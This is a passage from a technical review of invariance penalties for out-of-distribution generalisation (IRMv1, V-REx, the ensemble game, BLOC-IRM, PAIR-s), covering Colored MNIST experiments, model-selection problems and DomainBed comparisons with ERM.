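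### Why V-REx and IRMv1 leave a remainder

V-REx and IRMv1 both depend on the weights only through the product $\beta$. Let $c_e$ be the average of $XY$ in environment $e$ and $q_e$ the average of $X^2$. With half the squared error as the loss, the two penalties are

$$\text{V-REx: } \mathrm{Var}_e\big(L_{0,e} - c_e\beta + \tfrac{1}{2}q_e\beta^2\big), \qquad \text{IRMv1: } \frac{1}{m_e}\sum_e \big(q_e\beta^2 - c_e\beta\big)^2,$$

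where $m_e$ is the number of environments and $L_{0,e}$ is the loss in environment $e$ from always predicting zero. If $L_{0,e}$ is the same everywhere, both penalties start at $\beta^2$, which makes them quartic in $w$ and $\theta$. The benefit of using the feature, by contrast, is proportional to $\beta$. A small enough weight therefore always brings more benefit than penalty, provided the task signal exceeds the weight decay.

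When a model sees only colour in the two-bit problem, V-REx shrinks the weight on colour but never to zero. With $c_e$ equal to 0.8 and 0.6, $q_e$ equal to 1 and weight decay 0.1, that weight is $0.6/(1 + 0.02\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. It falls from 0.6 to 0.2 at $\lambda = 100$ and to about 0.03 at $\lambda = 1{,}000$. IGA, however, which penalises differences between the environments' loss gradients, removes colour completely at strength 30 because its penalty includes a quadratic term.

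IRMv1 behaves less predictably. For the same model its penalty is

$$\beta^2\big[(\beta - 0.7)^2 + 0.01\big],$$

which is zero at $\beta = 0$ and has another low point near 0.7, where the scale of the predictions is nearly right in both environments. Weight decay alone gives a weight of 0.6. A moderate IRMv1 penalty pulls it *up*, to about 0.68 at strength 10. At a strength of about 36, the lowest value of the whole objective jumps to a weight of about 0.02. Gradient descent may miss the jump, since the higher weight is still a local minimum. Someone who tried only moderate strengths would conclude that the penalty encourages the use of colour.

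### Tests on small models and digit images

Wang, He and Cui first tested the predicted critical strengths on the two-weight model. They trained it in 52 settings and estimated the strength at which the weight reached zero, without using the predictions in the fit. They dropped 24 settings that had too few usable measurements. They plotted 20 of the remaining 28, and these followed the predictions. Because the formulas describe this same model, the agreement mainly confirms that the algebra is correct.

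A harder test used one stable feature, one spurious feature and four noise features in four training environments, and reversed the spurious relation at test time. As the penalty grew stronger, V-REx gradually reduced its reliance on the spurious feature, while IRMv1's reliance changed non-monotonically. MMD-mean, which penalises differences in average feature values between environments, removed the spurious feature at a finite penalty strength.

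MMD-mean also damaged the stable feature, sooner with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. The feature's true average was the same in every environment, but its sample averages differed by chance. At strength 100, those differences added about 2.86 to a weight decay of 0.2 in the small samples and 0.05 in the large ones. By the single-feature formula, the small-sample penalty would remove the stable feature entirely, while the large-sample penalty would shrink it by about 6%. More data could therefore prevent most of this damage.

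Mean matching is not a general solution, though. In the two-bit Colored MNIST problem, both colours are equally common in every environment, so MMD-mean would not penalise the use of colour. It would also penalise a feature whose average changes between environments even if its relation to the label stays the same.

ReLU networks with one to three hidden layers showed broadly the same patterns, but the penalty strengths at which features disappeared varied with the architecture. The analysis is therefore more useful for understanding how a method behaves as its penalty grows than for choosing a penalty strength.

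The most realistic test used MNIST digits with 25% label noise and a bright corner marker as the spurious feature. The marker's correlation with the label averaged 0.70 in training and was −0.70 in the test environments. Wang, He and Cui measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With this much label noise, a perfect digit classifier has an AUC of 0.75. Using the marker as well would raise the training AUC to about 0.91, so ignoring it unavoidably lowers that AUC by about 0.16.

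One version used the same digit images in every environment. The other used different images in each environment, matched for digit and approximate appearance. The table shows selected points from the sweeps over penalty strength and gives the response to the marker as a share of ERM's response.

| Digit images | Method | Response to marker | AUC, true digit class | AUC, noisy test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
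| Same | ERM | 100% | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Same | MMD-mean | 1.0% | 0.981 | 0.734 |
| Same | V-REx | 0.6% | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Different | ERM | 100% | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different | V-REx | 8.8% | 0.961 | 0.545 |
| Different | Fishr, moderate penalty | 15.0% | 0.967 | 0.552 |
| Different | Fishr, stronger penalty | 1.3% | 0.914 | 0.543 |

With identical images, the penalties removed nearly all use of the marker without harming digit recognition. With different images, the stronger Fishr penalty removed most of the remaining marker response but damaged digit recognition, so the test score didn't improve. The version with different images had a quarter as many examples per environment, so the experiment can't separate the effect of image variation from that of sample size. The best penalty strengths also varied by orders of magnitude, and a developer would have to find them without seeing the test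 environment.

Penalising features one at a time can also do damage. In another experiment, two features shifted in opposite directions across environments, so the shifts cancelled when the features were added together. Penalising each feature separately destroyed the useful sum, while penalising only the part that did not cancel preserved it. But Wang, He and Cui supplied the correct pairing themselves, and they acknowledge that it generally can't be determined from a finite set of training environments. The earlier example from Rosenfeld and colleagues shows the opposite danger, that a sum can look stable in training and fail elsewhere.

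### Over-invariance

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, call the loss of useful stable features *over-invariance*. They define it for a set of invariant features $Z^c$ and a smaller subset $O^c$. The subset is over-invariant if it predicts the label as well as the full set in training but not in the test environment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tr}}[Y \mid O^c] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tr}}[Y \mid Z^c], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{te}}[Y \mid O^c] \ne \mathbb{E}_{\text{te}}[Y \mid Z^c].$$

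By this definition, over-invariance does not reduce in-distribution accuracy. A model might recognise cows by their horns alone and classify them accurately until it is shown a hornless breed. An invariance penalty can therefore do harm that in-distribution accuracy doesn't measure.

Their synthetic test had eight invariant and eight spurious inputs. The invariant inputs had averages of +10 or −10, depending on the label, but their standard deviations ranged from 0.1 to 5. Networks trained with IRMv1 or V-REx responded much more to some invariant inputs than to others. This is weak evidence against the penalties, because the least noisy inputs identify the label almost perfectly and a network gains little by learning the rest. A comparison with ERM on the same measure would show how much of this unevenness comes from the penalty. The proposed remedy adds a contrastive objective, which trains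 the model to recognise altered versions of the same example and is meant to encourage a wider range of features.

### Do the two accuracies rise together?

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also did better in new environments, across many models and datasets, including photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures. One might expect the opposite if spurious features mattered much in real data. The positive relationship held across architectures, training set sizes and training lengths, but it was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals.

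That pattern doesn't show that removing spurious features leaves in-distribution accuracy unchanged. A stronger model may make better use of both stable and spurious features, which raises in-distribution and OOD accuracy even if dropping the spurious features would raise OOD accuracy further.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for a trade-off by varying models in other ways. On Camelyon17, they took ten pretrained networks and retrained only the final layer of each, with ten random seeds and one to ten passes over the data. Within nearly every network, models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The differences were small, so they trained thousands more classifiers with an extra loss term that pushed the classifiers to rely on different features. Among these classifiers, OOD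 accuracy rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point, then fell.

The decline disappeared when they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. They argue that earlier studies missed such trade-offs by sampling too narrow a range of models. They also found inverse relationships, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, where the bird's background is the spurious feature.

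These results establish a trade-off among the models tested, but not that the tasks require one. Teney and colleagues note that methods using additional knowledge of the Camelyon17 task exceed the best in-distribution and OOD accuracies of their own models, so at least some of the apparent loss of in-distribution accuracy on that task was avoidable.

### Whether benchmarks can show a trade-off

Colored MNIST shows how the choice of test environment can hide a trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. If colour agreed with the label 78% of the time in the new environment, a classifier that follows colour would beat one that follows shape in both training and testing, even though colour is spurious. The shape classifier does better in the new environment only if colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time.

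*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou et al., 2025) argues that most popular benchmarks have this problem. It derives conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and shows that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are no longer positively related when those conditions hold. In most of the datasets it audits, the two are still positively related. A related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, that the spurious correlation must reverse or become much noisier in the new environment.

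This explains why a benchmark may not show a trade-off, but not how common harmful shifts are in practice. If benchmarks resemble real deployments, a positive relationship could mean that spurious features usually remain useful.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that average accuracy on existing test sets can hide failures on subsets of the examples. Their method, OODSelect, searches for test examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. For chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 on the full test set but −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of it. In PACS, a set of object images in different styles, the largest subset with a clear inverse relationship was only 6% of the test set.

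The search was designed to find negative correlations, so finding some is not surprising. The result is more convincing because the researchers tested the subsets on models that had played no part in the selection, and because choosing the most frequently misclassified examples instead gave only weak correlations. In the X-ray data, the models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including disorders of the lining of the lungs. That makes the subset clinically meaningful, but it doesn't show that a spurious feature is the cause.

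Dropping an unstable feature can also make predictions worse in a new environment. Suppose an unobserved cause $C$ has variance 1, and the label $Y$ and the input $X$ each equal $C$ plus independent noise of variance 1. The best prediction in training is $0.5X$, with a mean squared error of 1.5, and ignoring $X$ raises it to 2. The table shows two changes that each raise the variance of $X$ to 6.

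| What changes | Error using $X$ | Error ignoring $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of $C$ rises to 5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Variance of the noise in $X$ rises to 5 | 2.5 | 2 |

If all the variables are normally distributed, $X$ has the same distribution in both cases, so unlabelled data can't be used to decide whether to keep it. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) reports the same difficulty in simulations. Its method chooses features from the inputs in the new environment, but for pairs of shifts like these it made the same choices under both, and its error fell between those of always keeping and always dropping the feature.

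### Measuring the two costs separately

Researchers could separate the unavoidable drop in in-distribution accuracy from the avoidable drop by training a reference model on the same data with only the spurious feature removed. The accuracy gap between ERM and this reference would estimate the unavoidable drop. The gap between the reference and a model trained with an invariance penalty would estimate the avoidable drop, provided the penalised model no longer used the feature.

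*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) comes close to this design by training a reference model on grey images in a version of Colored MNIST. With 500 training images, the grey model reached 82.0% OOD accuracy and IRM reached 72.0%. With 2,000 images, they reached 93.0% and 91.0%, so most of IRM's shortfall disappeared with more data. The same comparison within the training environments would show how much in-distribution accuracy IRM loses unnecessarily.

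Spurious features are rarely this easy to remove from real data. A hospital's influence on a tissue slide, for example, is harder to remove than the colour of a digit. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking instead for natural interventions, events such as a pandemic that change the spurious relationship. Researchers would need to compare models across a range of penalty strengths and sample sizes, including models without the highest in-distribution accuracy. If the reference model matched ERM in distribution on most real tasks, the accuracy lost with invariance penalties would be due to the method. If it consistently fell short, developers would have to decide how much in-distribution accuracy to give up for protection against a shift that may never happen.

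## Whether training and model selection reach the intended solution

A game or a penalty is useful only if training finds the intended predictor and the developer then identifies it among the trained models. But the ensemble game may never converge, and the usual way of choosing between trained models favours those that rely on spurious features.

### Why the ensemble game oscillates

Ahuja and colleagues tracked the game on Colored Fashion MNIST, a version of Colored MNIST with clothing images. After an initial rise, the ensemble's training accuracy swung between about 88% and 75%. Its predictions correlated strongly with colour when accuracy was at its highest, and the correlation was close to zero when accuracy was at its lowest.

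The cause lies in how the two classifiers share their errors. For an image with label vector $y$ (1 for the correct class and 0 for the other) and ensemble probabilities $p$, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the scores $s_j$ of classifier $j$ is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial s_j} = y - p.$$

The formula is the same for both classifiers, but each trains on different images. A full cycle goes like this:

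1. The ensemble follows colour. It already classifies most images correctly, so the large errors come from images whose colour is misleading.
2. The classifier from the 80% environment trains. Colour misleads on 20% of its images, and correcting those errors shifts its weight against colour. The ensemble's reliance on colour drops, and so does its accuracy.
3. Large errors now come from images on which colour would have helped. The 90% environment has more of these, so its classifier shifts its weight back towards colour when its turn comes.

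The swings are weak early in training, when using colour improves predictions for far more images than it worsens. They grow as the ensemble fits the images whose labels colour predicts correctly, while the 80% environment's classifier keeps accumulating weight against colour.

This explains why the cycle continues, but not why the ensemble almost stops using colour at the cycle's low point. Colour helps prediction in both training environments, so neither environment's classifier would predict better without it. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, exact best replies by linear classifiers move the ensemble's weight on colour between 0.71 and 0.49, and its weight on shape between 0.21 and 0.35. The weight on colour is always larger, so the ensemble follows colour whenever colour and shape disagree. To bring that weight close to zero, the real networks must have departed from best replies,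 such as by overshooting or memorising individual images.

### Stopping at the low point

Ahuja and colleagues used the oscillation to choose their final model. They trained for at least one pass through the data, then stopped when training accuracy fell below a threshold chosen from the accuracy plot.

The stopped model is not an equilibrium, because the next turns would make the ensemble rely more on colour again. When Ahuja and colleagues let one run continue for much longer, the oscillations persisted. They found this reassuring because the ensemble keeps returning to the state they want. The persistent oscillations also mean that the theorem equating equilibria with invariant predictors doesn't cover the models they tested.

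They don't report test accuracy for other thresholds, but the choice must matter a great deal, because a model that follows colour is right about 10% of the time in the test environment, while the models they kept on Colored Fashion MNIST scored about 70%. The swings in the plots are somewhat larger than those in the runs behind the reported results, because the plotted runs used five gradient steps per turn instead of one.

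The published accuracies give a rough estimate of where in the cycle each run stopped. In these datasets the spurious feature depends only on the label, so a model's accuracy on images where the feature matches the label is the same in every environment, and so is its accuracy on images where it doesn't. The feature matches in 85% of training images and 10% of test images, so the training and test accuracies give two equations for these two unknowns. For ERM on Colored MNIST, the accuracy is 99.8% when the colour matches the label and 0.5% when it doesn't, as expected of a model that follows colour. The last two columns below come from the same calculation and are approximate, because the model may have memorised some of the training images.

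| Dataset | Representation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy where the feature matches | Accuracy where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Fixed | 63.4% | 59.9% | 64% | 59% |
| Colored MNIST | Learned | 64.0% | 49.1% | 67% | 47% |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | Fixed | 62.3% | 69.3% | 61% | 70% |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | Learned | 69.0% | 70.2% | 69% | 70% |
| Colored dSprites | Fixed | 53.4% | 48.6% | 54% | 48% |
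| Colored dSprites | Learned | 56.3% | 50.0% | 58% | 49% |
| Fashion MNIST with noise patches | Fixed | 51.5% | 62.0% | 49% | 63% |
| Fashion MNIST with noise patches | Learned | 47.7% | 61.5% | 45% | 63% |

Only the learned representation on Colored Fashion MNIST comes close to the ideal of 75% in both of the last columns. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes, the ensemble barely beats chance. On the images with noise patches, training stopped after training accuracy had fallen too far, and the ensemble treats the patch as evidence against the label it usually accompanies.

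As with FL Games, a model can get a higher test score by making that mistake. Always predicting the opposite of what the spurious feature indicates would score 90%, while a perfect invariant predictor would score 75%. Lowering the threshold can therefore raise test accuracy while making the model less invariant.

The rule also requires knowing why training accuracy dips. Ahuja and colleagues had built the datasets, so they could measure the correlation with colour. In an application where nobody has identified the spurious feature, a dip could just as well mean that the model has stopped using a reliable feature.

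### Testing in several environments

Zhang and colleagues ran into the same problem when they compared the game with IRMv1 and Fishr on their 19 versions of Colored MNIST. With full-batch training, the game did best of the three at the usual 10% agreement. When agreement exceeded 60%, it did worst and IRMv1 did best.

They therefore recommend reporting the average accuracy over all 19 environments and the gap between the best and worst. For Colored MNIST, two well-separated environments would be enough, because expected accuracy is linear in the agreement rate. The other 17 mainly reduce noise. The game's average of 65.7% and gap of 8.8 points imply about 70% accuracy at 5% agreement and 61% at 95%, so its lead in the usual test came from predicting the opposite of the label that colour suggested in training.

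The choice of test environments matters more on real datasets, which have no such line. For PACS and VLCS, Zhang and colleagues averaged accuracy over unused images from the three training domains and one new domain, so most of the average is in-distribution accuracy.

### Batch size

Zhang and colleagues' other main finding concerns batch size. Most earlier work on Colored MNIST had computed each gradient from all 50,000 training images, but they tried batches of 1,024. The table gives average accuracy and the best-to-worst gap over the 19 environments. IRMv0 is a variant of IRMv1 that penalises the gradient with respect to the whole classifier, not just a scale factor.

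| Method | Accuracy, full batch | Gap, full batch | Accuracy, small batches | Gap, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 3.4 | 68.3% | 2.0 |
| IRMv0 | 65.4% | 4.7 | 68.4% | 1.3 |
| REx | 67.4% | 3.8 | 68.4% | 1.7 |
| Fishr | 67.5% | 4.4 | 68.7% | 2.1 |
| Ensemble game | 65.7% | 8.8 | 67.7% | 1.7 |
| BLOC-IRM | – | – | 69.5% | 1.0 |

ERM averaged 49.2% with a gap of 90.7 points, and ERM on grey images averaged 73.4% with a gap of 0.3. Small batches helped every invariance method and removed most of the differences between them.

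Zhang and colleagues argue that full-batch training gets stuck in sharp local minima because its gradients have no random noise. As support, they plot the loss around two IRMv1 solutions and find it flatter around the one from small batches. They also tried three existing techniques for large-batch training. The best, which penalises sharpness, raised the average over seven methods from 67.0% to 67.6%, compared with 68.4% for small batches.

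The comparison has two other differences that could account for some of the gain. The full-batch runs made 500 updates, while the small-batch runs made about 9,800, from 200 passes in batches of 1,024. Zhang and colleagues also tuned the hyperparameters for small batches but kept the original ones for full batches. A full-batch run with as many updates and as much tuning would show how much the noise contributes.

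Ahuja and colleagues originally trained the game with batches of 256, not the full batch. Zhang and colleagues trained it for a fixed number of passes and got nearly the same average accuracy in ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, which is evidence that the game can work without a threshold on training accuracy. However, runs of equal length end at the same point in the order of turns, so their results could agree even if the ensemble were still oscillating.

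The game's small gap was also less robust than the other methods' gaps. When the two training environments had 90% and 85% agreement, its gap was 4.5 points, compared with 2.8 for IRMv1. When one colour was more common than the other, the gap was 7.8 points for the game and 3.3 for IRMv1.

### BLOC-IRM

BLOC-IRM, Zhang and colleagues' single-classifier alternative to the game, is a two-level problem with a consensus constraint. The constraint replaces the environments' separately trained classifiers $w^e$ with their average, which is the shared classifier closest to them in total squared distance. The representation $\Phi$ then minimises the losses under that average, plus the gradient penalty:

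$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \Big[ R^e(w^* \circ \Phi) + \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_w R^e(w^* \circ \Phi)\big\|^2 \Big], \qquad w^* = \frac{1}{m}\sum_e w^e, \quad w^e \in \arg\min_{w} R^e(w \circ \Phi).$$

In practice they replace each full minimisation with one gradient step. Each round of training then has three parts:

1. Starting from the shared classifier, take one step on each environment's loss separately.
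2. Average the results and give every environment the average.
3. Update the representation on the upper-level objective, including the effect that changing $\Phi$ has on step 1.

With plain gradient descent, the first two parts equal a single ERM step, because averaging several steps from the same starting point is the same as taking one step along the average gradient. The match is inexact in the Colored MNIST experiments, which used a separate Adam optimiser for each classifier. The algorithm is therefore close to IRMv0, except that the penalty acts only on the representation and the update accounts for how the classifier will respond.

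The form of the penalty affects accuracy. Replacing the original penalty with the REx penalty lowered average accuracy on Colored MNIST from 69.5% to 62.7%, and using IRMv1's scalar penalty lowered it to 67.1%.

BLOC-IRM also avoids the failure that Kamath and colleagues found in IRMv1. With 10% label noise and colour noise of 20% and 25%, IRMv1 had an average accuracy of 76.9% and a gap of 27.7 points, worse than ERM's 83.1% and 13.8 points. BLOC-IRM reached 84.2% and 11.0 points. This is clearer evidence that the failure occurs in real training than Kamath and colleagues' own network experiments, which showed little difference between IRMv1 and ERM. BLOC-IRM's lead over ERM is small, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and its accuracy is still below the 90% that a perfect digit classifier would score.

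### Why ordinary validation favours ERM

Even if some training run finds a good predictor, the developer still has to pick it out. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), the paper that introduced DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made this choice an explicit part of the comparison. Their benchmark offers three selection rules:

- **Training-domain validation.** Hold out part of the data from each training domain and choose the model that is most accurate on it.
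- **Leave-one-domain-out validation.** Hold out each training domain in turn, choose the hyperparameters that do best on the domains held out, and retrain on all of them.
- **Test-domain validation.** Choose the model that is most accurate on held-out data from the test domain.

Training-domain validation estimates in-distribution accuracy, which is close to what ERM optimises. On Colored MNIST, a model that predicts from colour scores 85% on this measure, while one that predicts from shape scores 75%. A search over penalty weights that uses this score will therefore tend to select one too small to have any effect.

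Leave-one-domain-out validation doesn't help there. With only two training environments, holding one out means there is no second environment for the invariance penalty to use. Colour also agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time in the held-out environment, so validation still favours models that rely on colour.

Test-domain validation avoids the problem by using data that a developer wouldn't have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that this makes it an invalid way to benchmark methods, though DomainBed limits the advantage by allowing only one test-domain measurement per run.

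Chen and colleagues used DomainBed's protocol, which tries 20 random hyperparameter settings, selects one model and repeats this three times. The table gives accuracy on Colored MNIST when the domain with 10% agreement is the unseen one.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 28.8% |
| Group robust optimisation | 9.9% | 38.1% |
| Fishr | 9.9% | 56.7% |
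| IRMv1 | 9.9% | 59.4% |

The methods look equally useless in the first column. The second column shows that the search had found much better models for IRMv1 and Fishr, but the usual selection rule did not choose them.

### PAIR-s

Chen and colleagues propose PAIR-s, which also considers the invariance penalties when choosing a model. They reason that someone who trains with a penalty already believes that low values of it go with good OOD performance, so the same belief should guide selection. The score is a weighted sum of the training loss and the penalties. The weights come from the ratio of training loss to penalty in completed runs, which Chen and colleagues raised by a factor of 100 to favour low penalties. Selection has three steps:

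1. In each run, consider only late checkpoints and keep the one with the best score.
2. Discard runs whose validation accuracy is below the midpoint between the lowest and highest among the runs.
3. Choose the remaining run with the best score.

The published pseudocode picks the *highest* score, although the aim calls for the lowest weighted loss, so the score presumably needs a minus sign.

The second step of PAIR-s can remove the model the developer wants, depending on how accurate the worst run is. Suppose the best run follows colour and has 85% validation accuracy, while a model that follows shape has 75%. If the worst run has 60%, the cut-off is 72.5% and the shape model is kept. If the worst run has 70%, the cut-off is 77.5% and the shape model is removed.

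With training-domain validation, PAIR-s raised IRMv1's accuracy in the domain with 10% agreement from 9.9% to 24.2%, and Fishr's from 9.9% to 22.6%. Group robust optimisation improved only to 13.0%. Despite these gains, all three remained below the 50% expected from random guessing. For IRMv1, PAIR-s recovered less than a third of the difference in accuracy between training-domain and test-domain validation.

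Selecting models with PAIR-s lowered IRMv1's accuracy in the other two domains, from 72.3% to 67.4% when the domain with 90% agreement was unseen and from 72.6% to 64.8% when the domain with 80% agreement was unseen. In both cases the training data include the domain with 10% agreement, so colour matches the label only about half the time overall and ordinary validation already favours models that use shape. IRMv1's average over the three domains rose only slightly, from 51.6% to 52.2%.

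Results on other data were also mixed. On PACS with training-domain validation, IRMv1's worst-domain accuracy rose from 73.1% to 80.4% and its average accuracy from 83.5% to 85.1%. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations, worst-domain accuracy rose from 35.6% to 37.0%, but average accuracy fell from 44.9% to 41.1%.

Part of the weakness may come from measurement noise. PAIR-s computes its losses on a single batch of training data at each checkpoint. In the two-bit problem, the gradient that IRMv1 penalises has a magnitude of 0.042 at the ERM solution. With DomainBed's default batch of 64 images, the sampling error of that gradient is about 0.039, so one batch is hardly enough to distinguish the ERM solution from an invariant predictor. On the roughly 4,700 images that DomainBed holds out per environment, the error would be about 0.005. Chen and colleagues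 acknowledge the noise and suggest spending more time on evaluation, which would take little compute compared with training. More evaluation would not help where the penalty favours the wrong predictor, as IRMv1's does when label noise is low.

Recent papers have not solved the selection problem. POGM's main 2025 results rely on test-domain validation. In the 2026 follow-up to OOD-TV-IRM, the validation data were little help in choosing the penalty's scale for house prices.

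### Learning features before applying the penalty

Most of these methods begin with ERM training and add the penalty later. The usual full-batch recipe for IRMv1 on Colored MNIST uses 190 passes of ERM, then 310 with a penalty weight of a million. A penalty that strong from the start could keep the network from learning anything, because a constant prediction already satisfies it. The length of the ERM phase is therefore another setting to choose, and Zhang and colleagues found that 50 passes were enough with small batches.

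In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022), Jianyu Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou argue that ERM is a poor source of these initial features because it stops learning new ones once it has enough to fit the data. Their method alternates between two phases. In the discovery phase, they reweight the data so that the features found so far are no longer enough to fit it, and a network has to learn others. In the synthesis phase, they train one network to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier ones, so that its representation contains every feature discovered. They apply an invariance penalty only after these phases, when training with it only has to select among features the network has already learned.

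FeAT, a later method from researchers who also worked on PAIR, has the same goal. It repeatedly trains the network on examples that its current features explain poorly, while preserving what it has learned from the rest. PAIR's developers recommend using it for deep networks before freezing the representation.

That advice is in tension with the PAIR paper, which justifies freezing an ERM representation on the grounds that ERM may already find all the useful features. Researchers could check this for a given task by freezing the representation and fitting a new last layer on labelled data from the test environment. If that layer does well, the representation contained the features and the penalty or the selection rule failed to use them. If it does badly despite having enough data, no choice of penalty weight for the last layer would have helped. A developer wouldn't have this test data,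 so the check can diagnose a method in research but cannot be used to choose a model for deployment.

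## Whether these methods beat well-tuned ERM on benchmarks

The strongest defence of ERM is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the original IRM paper. It compared fourteen methods, including ERM and IRM, on the seven image datasets in DomainBed. Every method had the same networks, data augmentation and number of hyperparameter trials. The study trained 58,000 models in total. Under each of the three model-selection rules, no method's average accuracy was more than one percentage point above ERM's, and no gain over ERM was statistically significant.

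ERM also slightly outperformed the best published results. It averaged 81.9% over four datasets, compared with 81.6% for the best published competitor on each dataset, which was a different method each time. Part of ERM's advantage came from a larger network, ResNet-50, where some earlier papers had used ResNet-18. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz take this as a sign that better generalisation within the training distribution accounts for most of the improvement in new domains.

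A tie with ERM may also mean only that the hyperparameter search turned the penalty off. Most of the methods behave like ERM at some hyperparameter settings, such as a penalty weight of zero, and ordinary validation favours those settings whenever the penalty lowers in-distribution accuracy.

The first version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study, from 2020, covered nine methods and reported scores for each dataset. With training-domain validation, ERM averaged 67.0% and IRM 66.0%. With test-domain validation, IRM was ahead, averaging 69.2% to ERM's 68.9%. The table separates Colored MNIST from the other six datasets.

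| Selection rule | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, other six | IRM, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% | 69.5% | 68.4% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 68.7% | 67.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 58.5% | 70.2% | 70.7% | 69.0% |

IRM's lead under test-domain validation comes entirely from Colored MNIST. Most of its deficit under training-domain validation comes from DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM 41.2%.

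Colored MNIST is also the only one of the seven datasets built so that the relation between image and label changes between domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in the others, the domain changes which images occur but probably not their correct labels. In theory, IRM has no advantage over ERM in that situation. DomainBed is therefore good evidence about which method to use on photographs, sketches and cartoons, but weak evidence about whether invariance penalties work as intended. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also had doubts about the datasets, because anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would start by labelling a few.

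### Does ERM already learn the right features?

Nobody has fully explained why ERM does so well. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) tested a well-known theory that bounds the error in a new domain by how much the domains differ, and found that it does not tightly explain ERM's results.

*Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022) conjectures that ERM already learns features good enough for new distributions, and that the failures come from the classifier on top. If so, retraining the last linear layer on a little data from the new environment would be enough, and "complex, expensive, highly variable regularization" of the whole network may be unnecessary.

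This argument supports ERM's representation more than ERM as a whole, because it still treats the ERM classifier as failing. A developer without labelled data from the new environment still needs a way to choose the last layer, and could use the ensemble game or PAIR to do so on frozen ERM features.

*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), which introduces FeAT, disputes the premise that ERM's features are good enough. When spurious features dominate the data, ERM learns them well and the invariant ones poorly. The paper also proves that training with IRMv1 alone can't learn new features, so it can't recover the ones ERM missed. The two papers agree that a penalty shouldn't be expected to supply features, but they differ on how often ERM's features are good enough, which probably varies by dataset.

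### How much tuning alone can add

*ERM++* (2023) shows how much the ERM baseline could still be improved. The method trains twice, first using a validation split to decide how long to train, then using all the data, including that split. It also starts from stronger pretrained weights. Across five DomainBed datasets, *ERM++* reports a gain of about 1% over MIRO and DiWA, two of the best specialised methods at the time, with 50% less compute than MIRO and 95% less than DiWA. The same techniques improved MIRO and DiWA, though the improved DiWA still didn't outperform ERM++.

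A gain of that size is as large as the largest lead over ERM in DomainBed. If an invariance method beats an older ERM baseline by a point, the baseline's weaker training recipe may explain the whole difference. The improved recipe could presumably help invariance penalties as well.

### The ensemble game on four synthetic datasets

Ahuja and colleagues tested the ensemble game on Colored MNIST and three similar datasets, with ten runs per method. F-IRM keeps the representation fixed and V-IRM learns it. The table gives mean test accuracy and standard deviation, in per cent. The last column shows results for ERM trained on images without the spurious feature.

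| Dataset | ERM | F-IRM | V-IRM | IRM | ERM, feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10.5 ± 0.7 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 49.1 ± 3.4 | 62.8 ± 9.6 | 71.4 ± 0.7 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | 22.5 ± 0.7 | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 55.3 ± 12.4 | 74.7 ± 0.5 |
| Colored dSprites | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 48.6 ± 3.1 | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 51.8 ± 6.0 | 67.0 ± 0.7 |
| Fashion MNIST with noise patches | 20.1 ± 8.1 | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 61.5 ± 0.5 | 63.9 ± 11.0 | 74.7 ± 0.5 |

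Both versions of the game beat ERM by more than 35 points on every benchmark. On Colored MNIST and Colored dSprites, random guessing would too, because the test reverses the correlation that ERM relies on. Robust optimisation, which minimises the worst training loss, did little better than ERM, scoring between 10.3% and 29.2%.

Ahuja and colleagues claim accuracy similar to or better than IRM's, with much lower variance. The accuracy claim holds if we take the better version of the game on each dataset. That version is within about one standard error of IRM on three datasets and about 15 points ahead on Colored Fashion MNIST, a gap of nearly four standard errors. But the better version varies by dataset, and a developer couldn't pick it without test data. On Colored MNIST, V-IRM is 14 points behind IRM and slightly below chance.

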